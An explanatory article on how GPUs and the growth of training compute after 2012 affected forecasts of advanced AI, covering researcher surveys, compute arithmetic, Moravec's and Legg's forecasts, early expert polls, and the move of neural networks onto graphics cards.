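# The deep learning revolution from 2012: how GPUs and scaling shortened AI timelines

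## AI timelines and computing power: the basics

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses examples to train large neural networks, which are programs made of many layers of simple arithmetic. It moved to the center of the field after AlexNet, a network trained on two GPUs (graphics processing units), won an image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. GPUs do many simple calculations at once and were first sold for video games. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found that the computation used to train milestone AI systems doubled about every 20 months until 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Many forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have since moved earlier, some by decades. Faster growth in computing may have brought advanced AI nearer, or it may mostly have changed people's expectations.

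### What a timeline is

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Careful forecasters give the probability that AI will have reached that level by each year, rather than naming a single year. These probabilities form a curve that climbs from near zero toward 100%. The median is the year when the curve crosses 50%, which means the forecaster thinks AI is as likely to reach the level by then as to reach it later or never. The 10% date is the year when the curve crosses 10%.

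*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) collected forecasts of advanced AI in late 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. For one definition of advanced AI, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the same forecast reached 20% in 2031 and 80% only in 2110. This wide range shows that the researchers as a group were very unsure, so 2047 is not a firm prediction.

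Grace and colleagues built that curve from three pairs of a year and a probability supplied by each respondent. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and filled in the years, and the other half received fixed years and filled in the probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The answers depended heavily on the form of the question. People who filled in years put even odds 17 years away, compared with 34 years for people who filled in probabilities. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give both equal weight.

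Averaging also hides disagreement. When Adamczewski pooled the survey's two main questions, the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% that full automation would become feasible by 2048. He recommends quoting at least two points on the curve rather than the median alone. Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that readers should treat the dates as rough estimates.

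Timelines also vary with who is forecasting and how. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the central estimates of prediction markets and of models that project from computing trends in the 2030s, when the figure from the latest published survey of researchers was still 2047. The survey reaches people who publish, and staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies publish less than they used to, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the most recent round.

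### Two definitions that sound alike

The 2047 date is for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey's second measure, full automation of labor, is the point when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

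Survey respondents expect full automation of occupations much later than HLMI, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues got a median of 2116 for full automation, 69 years after the median for HLMI, and a 10% date of 2037, ten years after the 10% date for HLMI. A similar gap appears in every round of the survey. Portfolio reports that in the fourth round, which ran in December 2024 and was published in September 2026, the medians were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation.

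The gap looks even stranger in the raw answers. Among respondents who gave years, the typical answers for HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 for 50% and 50 for 90%, according to Adamczewski. For full automation, they were 40, 70 and 100 years. So at 40 years, the typical respondent asked about occupations saw only a 10% chance of full automation, while the typical respondent asked about tasks put the chance of HLMI well above 50%.

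Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, though they list some candidates. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and name an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Thinking through concrete jobs may make people more cautious. Only the HLMI question tells them to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Others may make the easy mistake of answering about adoption, which the survey's wording excludes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, for example, describes full automation as requiring economic deployment.

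Whatever the reason, a forecaster who took both definitions literally could hardly give both dates and be consistent. Any statement about what AI researchers expect should include the definition used, especially since Adamczewski found that the earlier date, for HLMI, gets far more coverage.

Both definitions also require machines to do the work "more cheaply" than human workers. A machine that could do every job, but at a thousand times a human's wage, would not qualify, so respondents are partly forecasting the price of computation.

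### How training works, and why its cost is countable

A neural network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results. Training is the search for good weights. The smallest possible network has one weight, and it could estimate a taxi fare by multiplying the distance by that weight. Suppose the only training example is a two-kilometer ride that cost $6. If the weight starts at 1, the output is $2 and the error is $4.

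To find which way to move the weight, the training program calculates how fast the square of the error changes as the weight changes. This rate is the gradient, and here it is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. The minus sign means that a larger weight gives a smaller error, so the program raises the weight by a small fraction of 16, say a twentieth, which is 0.8. With a weight of 1.8, the output is $3.60 and the error is $2.40. Another round brings the weight to 2.28 and the error to $1.44. Each round removes 40% of the remaining error, and after ten rounds the estimate is within three cents of the true fare.

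Large networks have billions of weights and train on very many examples, but the procedure is the same. A forward pass computes the output, then a backward pass works back through the layers, computing a gradient for every weight. An epoch is one run through all the examples, and training may take many epochs.

Nearly all of this is addition and multiplication, so it is possible to count. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. Each connection in the network costs about two FLOP in the forward pass. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because each layer needs two calculations of that size: one for how the error depends on the layer's weights, and one for how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the previous layer can be corrected in turn. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*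 turns this into a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 2 × connections × 3 × examples × epochs

Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. The AI company OpenAI calculated it for AlexNet in its 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*. The forward pass took 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, and training ran for 90 epochs on 1.2 million images. Counting each step as two FLOP, and tripling the result to include the backward pass, gives just under 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

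The number can also be calculated from the hardware, using the speed of the chips in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP/s measures a rate, like kilometers and kilometers per hour. AlexNet's two cards had a top speed of 1.58 × 10^12 FLOP/s each and ran for five to six days. Chips rarely reach their top speed, partly because they wait for data to arrive from memory, so OpenAI assumed they ran at a third of it. Multiplying the cards' combined top speed by the running time and by one third again gives about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. This method can easily be off by a factor of two, but that matters little when the quantities being compared differ by factors of thousands or millions.

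OpenAI states its results in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in a day, about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Training AlexNet took around 0.006 petaflop/s-days. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a language model from the company xAI, as the largest known training run, at roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than AlexNet. AlexNet's two cards would have needed about fifteen million years to do that much computation.

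### Doubling times

A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. That factor is 2 × 2 = 4 for a doubling time of six months, and the square root of 2, about 1.4, for 24 months.

The 24-month figure is the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles about every two years. People often simplify this to a doubling of computing performance every two years. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute grew at roughly that pace until about 2010, and faster after that. OpenAI's earlier estimate, based on fewer systems, was a doubling time of 3.4 months from 2012. The November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a doubling time of 5.2 months for the most advanced language models.

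| Doubling time | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over ten years | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.4× | 0.15 | 32× | Moore's law |
| 20 months | 1.5× | 0.18 | 64× | Training compute before 2010 |
| 6 months | 4× | 0.60 | 1 million× | Training compute, 2010 to 2022 |
| 5.2 months | 5× | 0.70 | 9 million× | Leading language models |
| 3.4 months | 12× | 1.06 | 40 billion× | OpenAI's estimate from 2012 |

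The ten-year column is an extrapolation, and any of these trends could end sooner. It shows how much small differences in doubling time matter. Over a decade, a doubling time of 3.4 months produces about 40,000 times as much growth as one of 6 months.

### Compute, data and algorithms

Sevilla and colleagues and OpenAI both name compute, data and algorithms as the three inputs to progress in AI. More data gives a network more examples to train on, and better algorithms let it reach the same performance with less computation. Testing a good idea can also take little compute. OpenAI estimates that the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed only 0.089 petaflop/s-days, well within the reach of a university.

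Compute gets most of the attention in forecasting partly because it is easier to measure than the other inputs to AI progress, which does not make it the most important. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of various inputs. Researchers thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, but their answers were fairly similar across inputs, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that some had probably misunderstood the question.

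Training compute grows when chips improve, but also when developers buy more chips or run them for longer. OpenAI attributed the growth it measured mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI.

### How compute can shorten a timeline

Cheaper computation lets researchers use known methods sooner. Suppose a method works but costs ten times what any laboratory can afford. If the price of computation halves every two years, laboratories must wait about six and a half years to use it. If someone finds that a different kind of chip does the same job at a tenth of the cost, they can use it immediately. OpenAI notes that using GPUs for machine learning was uncommon before 2012, so this kind of gain was still available to many researchers.

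Spending can make compute grow faster than forecasters assumed. If an ability needs a million times more training compute than the largest run so far, compute must double twenty times. That takes 40 years at the pace of Moore's law, but ten years at one doubling every six months. A forecaster who is right about the requirement can therefore be wrong about the date by thirty years. Budgets cannot outgrow the economy for long, however, which limits this acceleration. Developers can also increase compute by running the chips for longer, but Epoch AI reckons that training runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and that on current trends the leading developers will reach that length around 2027.

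Scaling can also shorten timelines by changing beliefs about what advanced AI requires. Someone may believe that no amount of computation will produce it without ideas that nobody has had yet. If networks keep improving as they get larger, and predictably enough for researchers to fit formulas to the improvement (scaling laws), that person may decide that fewer new ideas are necessary, or none. Their forecast then moves decades earlier, even though chips have not become cheaper.

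GPUs and scaling can shorten AI timelines by bringing forward the date when advanced AI arrives, or by changing forecasts of that date. Cheaper chips bring the arrival date forward whether or not forecasters notice. If people come to believe that scale is enough, their forecasts change, but that alone does not move the arrival date. Perhaps scale was always going to be enough, and they were slow to see it. But investors who believe in scale pay for larger training runs, which may bring the date forward. Changes in forecasts are easier to document because forecasts are on record, with dates and often names. Nobody can observe the arrival date of something that has not arrived, so any claim that GPUs moved it rests on an argument about what would have happened without them.

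The passage of time can make a forecast seem to have changed more than it did. Portfolio reports that the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away in the 2016 survey and 18 years away in the 2024 one. Eight years of that 27-year drop came from the time between the surveys, and the other 19 came from the median date moving from 2061 to 2042.

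## Before 2012: forecasts from hardware trends and a field that doubted neural networks

Few AI researchers published forecasts of human-level AI in the decades before 2012. Some of those who did based their forecasts on the falling price of computers, which they could chart, and assumed that the software would be ready at about the same time as the hardware.

### Moravec's calculation

The roboticist Hans Moravec set out this reasoning in detail in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He asked how fast a computer must be to do the brain's work, and when such a computer would be cheap. He measured speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), where an instruction is one basic step of a program.

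He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes:

100 instructions × 1 million points × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

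The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing for its size, matching all of it takes 100,000 times the retina's 1,000 MIPS, which is 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialized chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about the same fraction of his brainpower to chess, but he had no separate measurement of that fraction, so the check is weak.

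The largest supercomputers of 1998 already ran at a few million MIPS, and Moravec expected their successors to pass 100 million within a decade. But they cost tens of millions of dollars, and he doubted anyone would spend that much to imitate one person. So he asked when a machine that fast would cost about $1,000. Computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He concluded that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

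That date depends heavily on how often computing power doubles. Moravec reports that individual AI programs had about 500 MIPS available in 1998. Reaching 100 million MIPS from there takes between 17 and 18 doublings, which would end around 2016 if power doubled every 12 months, 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and 2033 if it doubled every two years.

Even large errors in estimating the brain's computing power have a modest effect on the forecast date. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), Anders Sandberg doubted that the retina was a fair sample of the brain, since it is flat and highly specialized while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network. He made a rough estimate from the number of signals passing through the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec agreed that the retina is not typical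 but thought his estimate could be either too high or too low. A hundredfold error is fewer than seven doublings, so it would shift the date by about 7 years at the fastest pace of doubling and 13 at the slowest. Forecasters returned to comparisons with the brain two decades later, in the biological anchors model.

The date is for hardware, though, and a computer as fast as a brain still needs a program. Moravec's figure is also for running a trained system, not training it. He expected training to happen on factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, with the results copied into each robot.

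Moravec's earlier forecasts had failed. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a 1978 essay, he put the gap between computers and the brain at a factor of one million and thought it could be closed in ten years. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) explains that in the 1970s he was imagining an Apollo-scale project costing a few billion dollars, which nobody funded. By 1998 the largest supercomputers had passed the trillion operations per second that he originally thought necessary, but AI researchers were not using them. His early dates were wrong partly because he overestimated what people would spend. The 1998 forecast assumed that AI would have to wait for cheap machines, so it did not allow for the huge training budgets that came later.

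### Kurzweil and Legg

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, describe his 1999 argument for such dates, which treated biological evolution, technology and computing as cases of a single accelerating pattern, with Moore's law as a key input. They think the main evidence for this pattern is Kurzweil's own expertise. Moravec's argument is easier to check, because a critic can dispute the retina figure, the size ratio or the price trend separately. The two men's dates are close, but they hardly count as independent evidence because both rely on the same trend in computing.

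Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, took up Kurzweil's argument around 2001. In his December 2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2025. He still considered 2025 the most likely year, but now gave a distribution with a mean of 2028 and 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036. In the comments, Carl Shulman objected that people with similar expertise disagreed strongly, so Legg could justify such a narrow range only by explaining why they were wrong. Legg replied that few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing, and that the few he had asked gave similar dates, though he admitted they were probably a biased sample.

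Legg kept the forecast through the deep learning boom. He repeated it in 2011, and in October 2023 he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that he moved his timeline forward on November 25, 2026.

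Legg's date barely moved in the years when computing for AI grew fastest. He had already assumed that computing power would keep growing and that researchers would find methods to use it, so he had little reason to revise his forecast after AlexNet. His 2009 forecast, with a mean of 2028 and a most likely year of 2025, implies a median of around 2027, so "50% by 2028" is slightly later. "Minimal" AGI may also be easier to reach than the "roughly human level" of 2009.

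### Four small polls

Polls of researchers before 2012 were rare and small. Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe four of them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* as background to their own 2012–2013 survey. Muehlhauser (2016) gives clearer figures for the oldest poll in a history of AI forecasting written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization.

| Poll | Respondents | What they forecast | Answers |
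|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Michie, 1972 | 67 British and American computer scientists in or close to the field | Computers with adult human-level intelligence | 27% within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, 42% later |
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | 123 votes | Machines that simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 19% within 50 years, 41% later, 41% never |
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 attendees | Passing third grade; passing a Turing test; Nobel-level research | Even odds by 2030, 2040 and 2045 respectively |
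| Winter Intelligence Conference, Oxford, 2011 | 35 attendees | Human-level machine intelligence | Even odds by 2050 (median) |

Müller and Bostrom print the answers to Michie's 1972 poll as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably counts of people. Converted to percentages, these counts come close to Muehlhauser's figures. Michie does not seem to have asked how confident people were, so his poll cannot show when respondents thought human-level AI would be 10% or 90% likely. More than a quarter of them wrongly expected it by 1992.

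The AI@50 conference in 2006 marked fifty years since the Dartmouth conference that launched AI as a field. Prominent AI researchers, graduate students and a few theorists were among those who answered a multiple-choice poll there. Four in five thought that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do so. Three years later, survey respondents at the AGI-09 conference gave even odds that AI would be capable of Nobel-level research by 2045.

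The polls differed in their questions and audiences, and nothing that happened in AI between 2006 and 2009 explains the difference in results. The AI@50 question set a very high bar, since "every other aspect of human intelligence" could include much more than useful work. Most people who travel to a conference on artificial general intelligence think it is worth working on now. The AGI-09 respondents answered on paper and not anonymously, and nobody recorded how many attendees declined. The Oxford poll was anonymous, and 41% of those asked took part. Müller and Bostrom note that the Oxford group overlapped significantly with the AGI-09 group but was a little more cautious.

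The four polls contain fewer than 250 responses across almost forty years, and Muehlhauser knows of no expert survey between 1972 and 2005. The polls cannot show what the typical AI researcher expected in 2011. At most, they suggest that enthusiasts put even odds at around 2040 to 2050, while most of a broader group of AI researchers expected a much longer wait.

### Why researchers avoided giving dates

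Much of the field had learned to distrust such forecasts. Muehlhauser puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had pushed his forecast back, expecting an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years.

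Muehlhauser also finds that later writers exaggerate this early optimism. An often-cited 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. Most early AI papers gave no forecast at all, and skeptics may have had less reason to publish one.

From the mid-1970s, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Investment boomed again in the early 1980s, but mainly in expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions on a narrow task. At a 1984 panel, senior researchers warned that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter". Muehlhauser examined a collection of forecasts that includes only three published individual predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. Moravec made two of them and the AI scientist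 David Waltz made the third. All three extrapolated computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's.

Researchers were still cautious just before AlexNet. In the comments on his 2009 post, Legg wrote that most of the AGI researchers he knew left AGI out of their papers for fear of seeming like cranks. The lack of published predictions is therefore poor evidence that researchers privately expected a long wait. It also makes later changes in opinion hard to measure, because a researcher who first gave a date in 2015 may have changed their mind or may just have become willing to state their view.

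Published forecasts of human-level AI have a poor record. Armstrong and Sotala studied a database of 257 AI predictions going back to the 1950s and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no evidence for it.

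Muehlhauser warns against reading too much into patterns like these. The collection he examined, which seems to be a version of the same data, contains 65 forecasts. About 70% of them came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people whom one interviewer contacted in 2011 and 2012. A search of the machine learning community might have found quite different forecasts.

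Legg's 2009 forecast, with a mean 19 years ahead, was in the usual range for such predictions, and their track record gave little reason to trust it. The forecast is unusual because its date stayed the same as the years passed, whereas a forecaster who always says "20 years" moves the date a year later every year.

### Neural networks out of favor

Even researchers who were optimistic about AI had little reason to bet on neural networks. Enthusiasm for them had collapsed twice. The networks of the late 1950s had a single layer and could not represent complicated patterns, and nobody knew how to train deeper ones efficiently. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book proving limits on simple networks. According to one textbook that Muehlhauser cites, research funding then fell to almost nothing.

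Interest in neural networks returned in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation. Yann LeCun used it to train networks that read handwritten digits, and at one point his system read more than 10% of the checks deposited in the United States. But the networks did poorly on larger, more complex images, and some researchers moved on to other work. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a Princeton AI course in the fall of 2008 that presented neural networks as something of a backwater.

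By then many researchers preferred support vector machines, which learn to separate two categories by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. This is a well-defined mathematical problem with a single best answer. By contrast, the weights a neural network learns depend on where training starts, and it is hard to say why they work. Neural networks also performed badly on big problems, so researchers could reasonably conclude that the method was at fault.

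With hindsight, the networks were mostly too small. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had just 60,000 weights. Understanding AI argues that the chips of the 1990s could not have trained a much larger one, and that collecting enough labeled images would have been enormously expensive. Few people at the time were looking to scale for an explanation. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who began building a very large image collection in 2007, recalls that her colleagues worked with tiny amounts of data and doubted that more would help.

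A forecaster could trust hardware trends and still doubt neural networks. In his replies to the 1998 commentary, Moravec wrote that more specialized ways of organizing control and learning seemed much better for robots. Legg's guess in 2009 was closer to what happened. He thought that within ten years deep belief networks, an early kind of deep neural network, or one of several other methods would be able to do the job of the brain's cortex in an AGI.

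### Was hardware the bottleneck?

Many researchers thought that computers were already fast enough but that nobody knew what program to run on them. According to Moravec, his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that human-level AI needed theoretical breakthroughs rather than better machines. If that is right, trends in computer prices are almost useless for predicting when AI will arrive.

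Moravec replied that researchers had never really tested the alternative. Between 1960 and 1990, general computing power grew 100,000-fold, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS. Budgets shrank, more groups shared the money, and each group bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. AI researchers' computers began to improve around 1990, and their programs improved as a result. In the late 1980s, text-reading software ran on machines of about 10 MIPS and relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Programs that learned from examples replaced it on machines above 100 MIPS.

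The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether these examples were typical. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they seemed to need so much computing. Others had chosen problems they thought were hard because a program had to know so much, and faster chips would not supply that knowledge. Hanson also pointed out that if computing per researcher determined the pace of progress, funders should dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

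Moravec answered with a small model. In it, 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. The researchers reach that level in year 20. If funders keep only ten researchers and spend the savings on computers, those ten have enough power by year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, since many discoveries depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He still called computing power the "pacing factor" under the conditions of the time, but he conceded a good deal to Hanson by making progress also depend on having enough people trying enough ideas.

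The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch objected that speed was only one necessary condition, and that programs also needed a suitable structure and ways to represent knowledge. Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but it achieved little. In his essay *ripples and puddles*, Moravec allowed that missing concepts might be the obstacle for reasoning, but called the idea "preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second, enough to overwhelm the computers of the time whatever program they ran.

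Legg accepted much of the objection but still expected AI soon. In 2009 he wrote that computing power was unlikely to remain the obstacle and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. More computing power would let them test more ideas and use algorithms less efficient than the brain's. In the 2023 interview he added that as computing power and data become plentiful, methods that can exploit them become more valuable, so more people look for such methods. He was recalling this reasoning after the methods had appeared. In his 2009 post, he put more weight on what neuroscience was revealing about the brain's design.

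Before 2012, the evidence could not settle this dispute. Progress in vision and speech had followed hardware, as Moravec said, but skeptics could reply that reasoning and common sense were different. A better test would be to take a method that researchers had largely given up on and see whether it started to work when little changed except its scale.

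## 2004 to 2013: neural networks move to graphics processors

Between 2004 and 2013, a few research groups moved neural networks from ordinary processors to GPUs. Most of them ran old methods faster on cheap hardware, so their experiments come close to testing whether neural networks had failed for lack of computing power. In their papers, several of these researchers said they expected larger networks to work better, at a time when many of their colleagues had given up on neural networks. The papers do not forecast when advanced AI will arrive.

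### Why a layer suits a GPU

An ordinary computer's main chip, the central processing unit (CPU), has a few fast cores and uses much of its area to store recently used data and manage the order of instructions. A GPU devotes more of its transistors to arithmetic. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) used the Nvidia GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 small cores. A card like this is fast only if the work splits into many pieces that can run at the same time.

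A neural network layer splits up easily. Take a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which has 1 million weights. To compute one output, the program multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the 1,000 products. No output depends on any other, so different cores can compute them at the same time. The program can also handle many examples together. With 1,000 examples, the inputs fill a table of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, the weights fill another, and the outputs are the product of these two tables, or matrices:

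1,000 outputs × 1,000 examples × 1,000 inputs = 1 billion multiplications

With the additions, that is about 2 billion FLOP.

The card must also fetch the numbers, each of which takes up 4 bytes. Suppose it does a trillion FLOP per second, roughly what Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) got from each card with well-written code in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*. Suppose it also reads 100 gigabytes per second from its own memory, as the GTX 280 did, and that its link to the rest of the computer carries 1 gigabyte per second, as in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, 2005).

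| | One example | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2 million FLOP | 2 billion FLOP |
| Weights, inputs and outputs | 4 megabytes | 12 megabytes |
| Time for the arithmetic | 0.002 milliseconds | 2 milliseconds |
| Time to move the data within the card | 0.04 milliseconds | 0.12 milliseconds |
| Time to move the data to or from the card | 4 milliseconds | 12 milliseconds |

With one example, the cores spend about 95% of their time waiting for weights to arrive from the card's memory. With 1,000 examples, the card uses each weight 1,000 times after loading it, so the arithmetic takes longer than the loading. The link between the card and the rest of the computer is still too slow, however. Raina and colleagues found that multiplying two matrices of this size took about 20 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent on transfers. They put the arithmetic at 0.5% of the total, which is hard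 to believe because it implies 20 trillion FLOP per second. But even at 1 trillion FLOP per second, the arithmetic would take only a tenth of the total time.

They solved this by keeping the weights on the card throughout training and sending over the examples in large batches. The card's memory therefore limited the size of the network. The GTX 280 had 1 gigabyte, enough for 250 million weights if it held nothing else.

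Steinkraus and colleagues considered support vector machines and decision trees for the GPU but rejected them because they fetch too much data from memory. Other researchers later ran support vector machines on GPUs, but the hardware was better suited to neural networks, which were less fashionable at the time.

### Neural networks as pictures

Before 2007, programmers had to describe a problem as graphics to run it on a GPU. In *GPU implementation of neural networks*, Oh and Jung (2004) stored the weights and inputs as textures, the images that games wrap around objects. They had the GPU draw a rectangle that filled the screen. To color each pixel, the GPU multiplied a row of weights by a column of inputs, so the picture was the layer's output.

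Their network, already trained, found text in images about 20 times as fast on the GPU as on a CPU. They do not name the CPU or describe the code it ran. The GPU spent 88% of its time creating the textures and only 6% multiplying matrices.

Steinkraus and colleagues went further and trained a network on the GPU, using about twenty small drawing programs. With 1,000 units in the middle layer, an Nvidia card trained the network 3.3 times as fast as their basic code on a Pentium 4. But Intel's math library made the same Pentium 2.2 times as fast, so the GPU was only 1.5 times as fast as good CPU code. For a network with 200 units, the Pentium with Intel's library was faster than the GPU. An ATI card trained seven times as fast, but it rounded numbers so coarsely that the network made about twice as many errors.

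In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) sped up convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. They rearranged the calculation so that each layer became a matrix multiplication. The networks then ran 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast on a CPU with a tuned math library and 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast on a GPU, so most of the gain did not need a GPU.

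Steinkraus and colleagues also preferred gaming cards because special-purpose machine learning hardware was usually expensive, poorly documented and obsolete within a few years. Graphics cards cost $200 to $500, and a new generation that could run the same code came out regularly. The latest upgrade had doubled their speed.

### CUDA

Nvidia unveiled CUDA, its system for general computing on GPUs, in 2006 and released the software in 2007, according to BTW Media's *Jensen Huang's long CUDA bet turned the GPU into a computing platform*. CUDA let programmers write for the GPU in a version of the C language. They wrote a short program called a kernel, and the GPU ran thousands of copies at once on different pieces of data. Nvidia also supplied libraries of mathematical functions, so researchers no longer had to represent matrices as images.

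Nvidia did not design CUDA for AI. The first cards that supported it sold for $599 and $449, initially to "hardcore gamers", according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia Unveils Latest Graphics Chips* (2006). Nvidia (2006) advertised speeds up to 100 times those of traditional approaches and named seismic processing, bioscience and financial modeling as uses for the trial version. Understanding AI reports that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was not specifically thinking about neural networks.

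Ian Buck, whom Computer Weekly (2026) describes as the man who essentially built CUDA, did know about neural networks, though. He was second author of the 2005 paper with Steinkraus. CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, and Computer Weekly reports that CUDA made no profit for a decade. Neural network researchers got a cheap parallel computer that Nvidia had developed for other customers.

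### Larger networks in 2009

Raina and colleagues used CUDA to train deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabeled examples one layer at a time. The published networks they listed had 1.6 to 3.8 million weights. Training could take weeks on a CPU, and they thought larger models or more data might bring "very significant performance benefits". They cited language processing, where simple models had beaten complex ones because researchers could train the simple ones on far more text.

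They compared the GTX 280 with a dual-core CPU running a highly tuned math library. The speed-up ranged from 13 times for the smallest network to 73 times for the largest, which had 45 million weights. The GPU trained that largest network on a million examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU took 35 hours. For networks in which each unit takes input from only a patch of the image, the speed-up was about 10 times. The experiments did not test whether larger networks worked better.

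Two versions of the paper's abstract circulate. One gives a speed-up of up to 70 times, which matches the paper's timings, and the other gives up to 55. Raina and colleagues don't explain the difference in either version. The top figure for a second method, sparse coding, also differs slightly (15 and 16), so they may have repeated the timings between drafts.

In April 2009 Alex Krizhevsky, who later built AlexNet at the University of Toronto, reported an even larger speed-up in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*. The main step of his convolutional network ran 125 to 150 times as fast on a graphics processor as on an Intel Core 2 Duo. His network sorted small photographs into ten classes and got 58% right, below the 65% he had reached with other methods.

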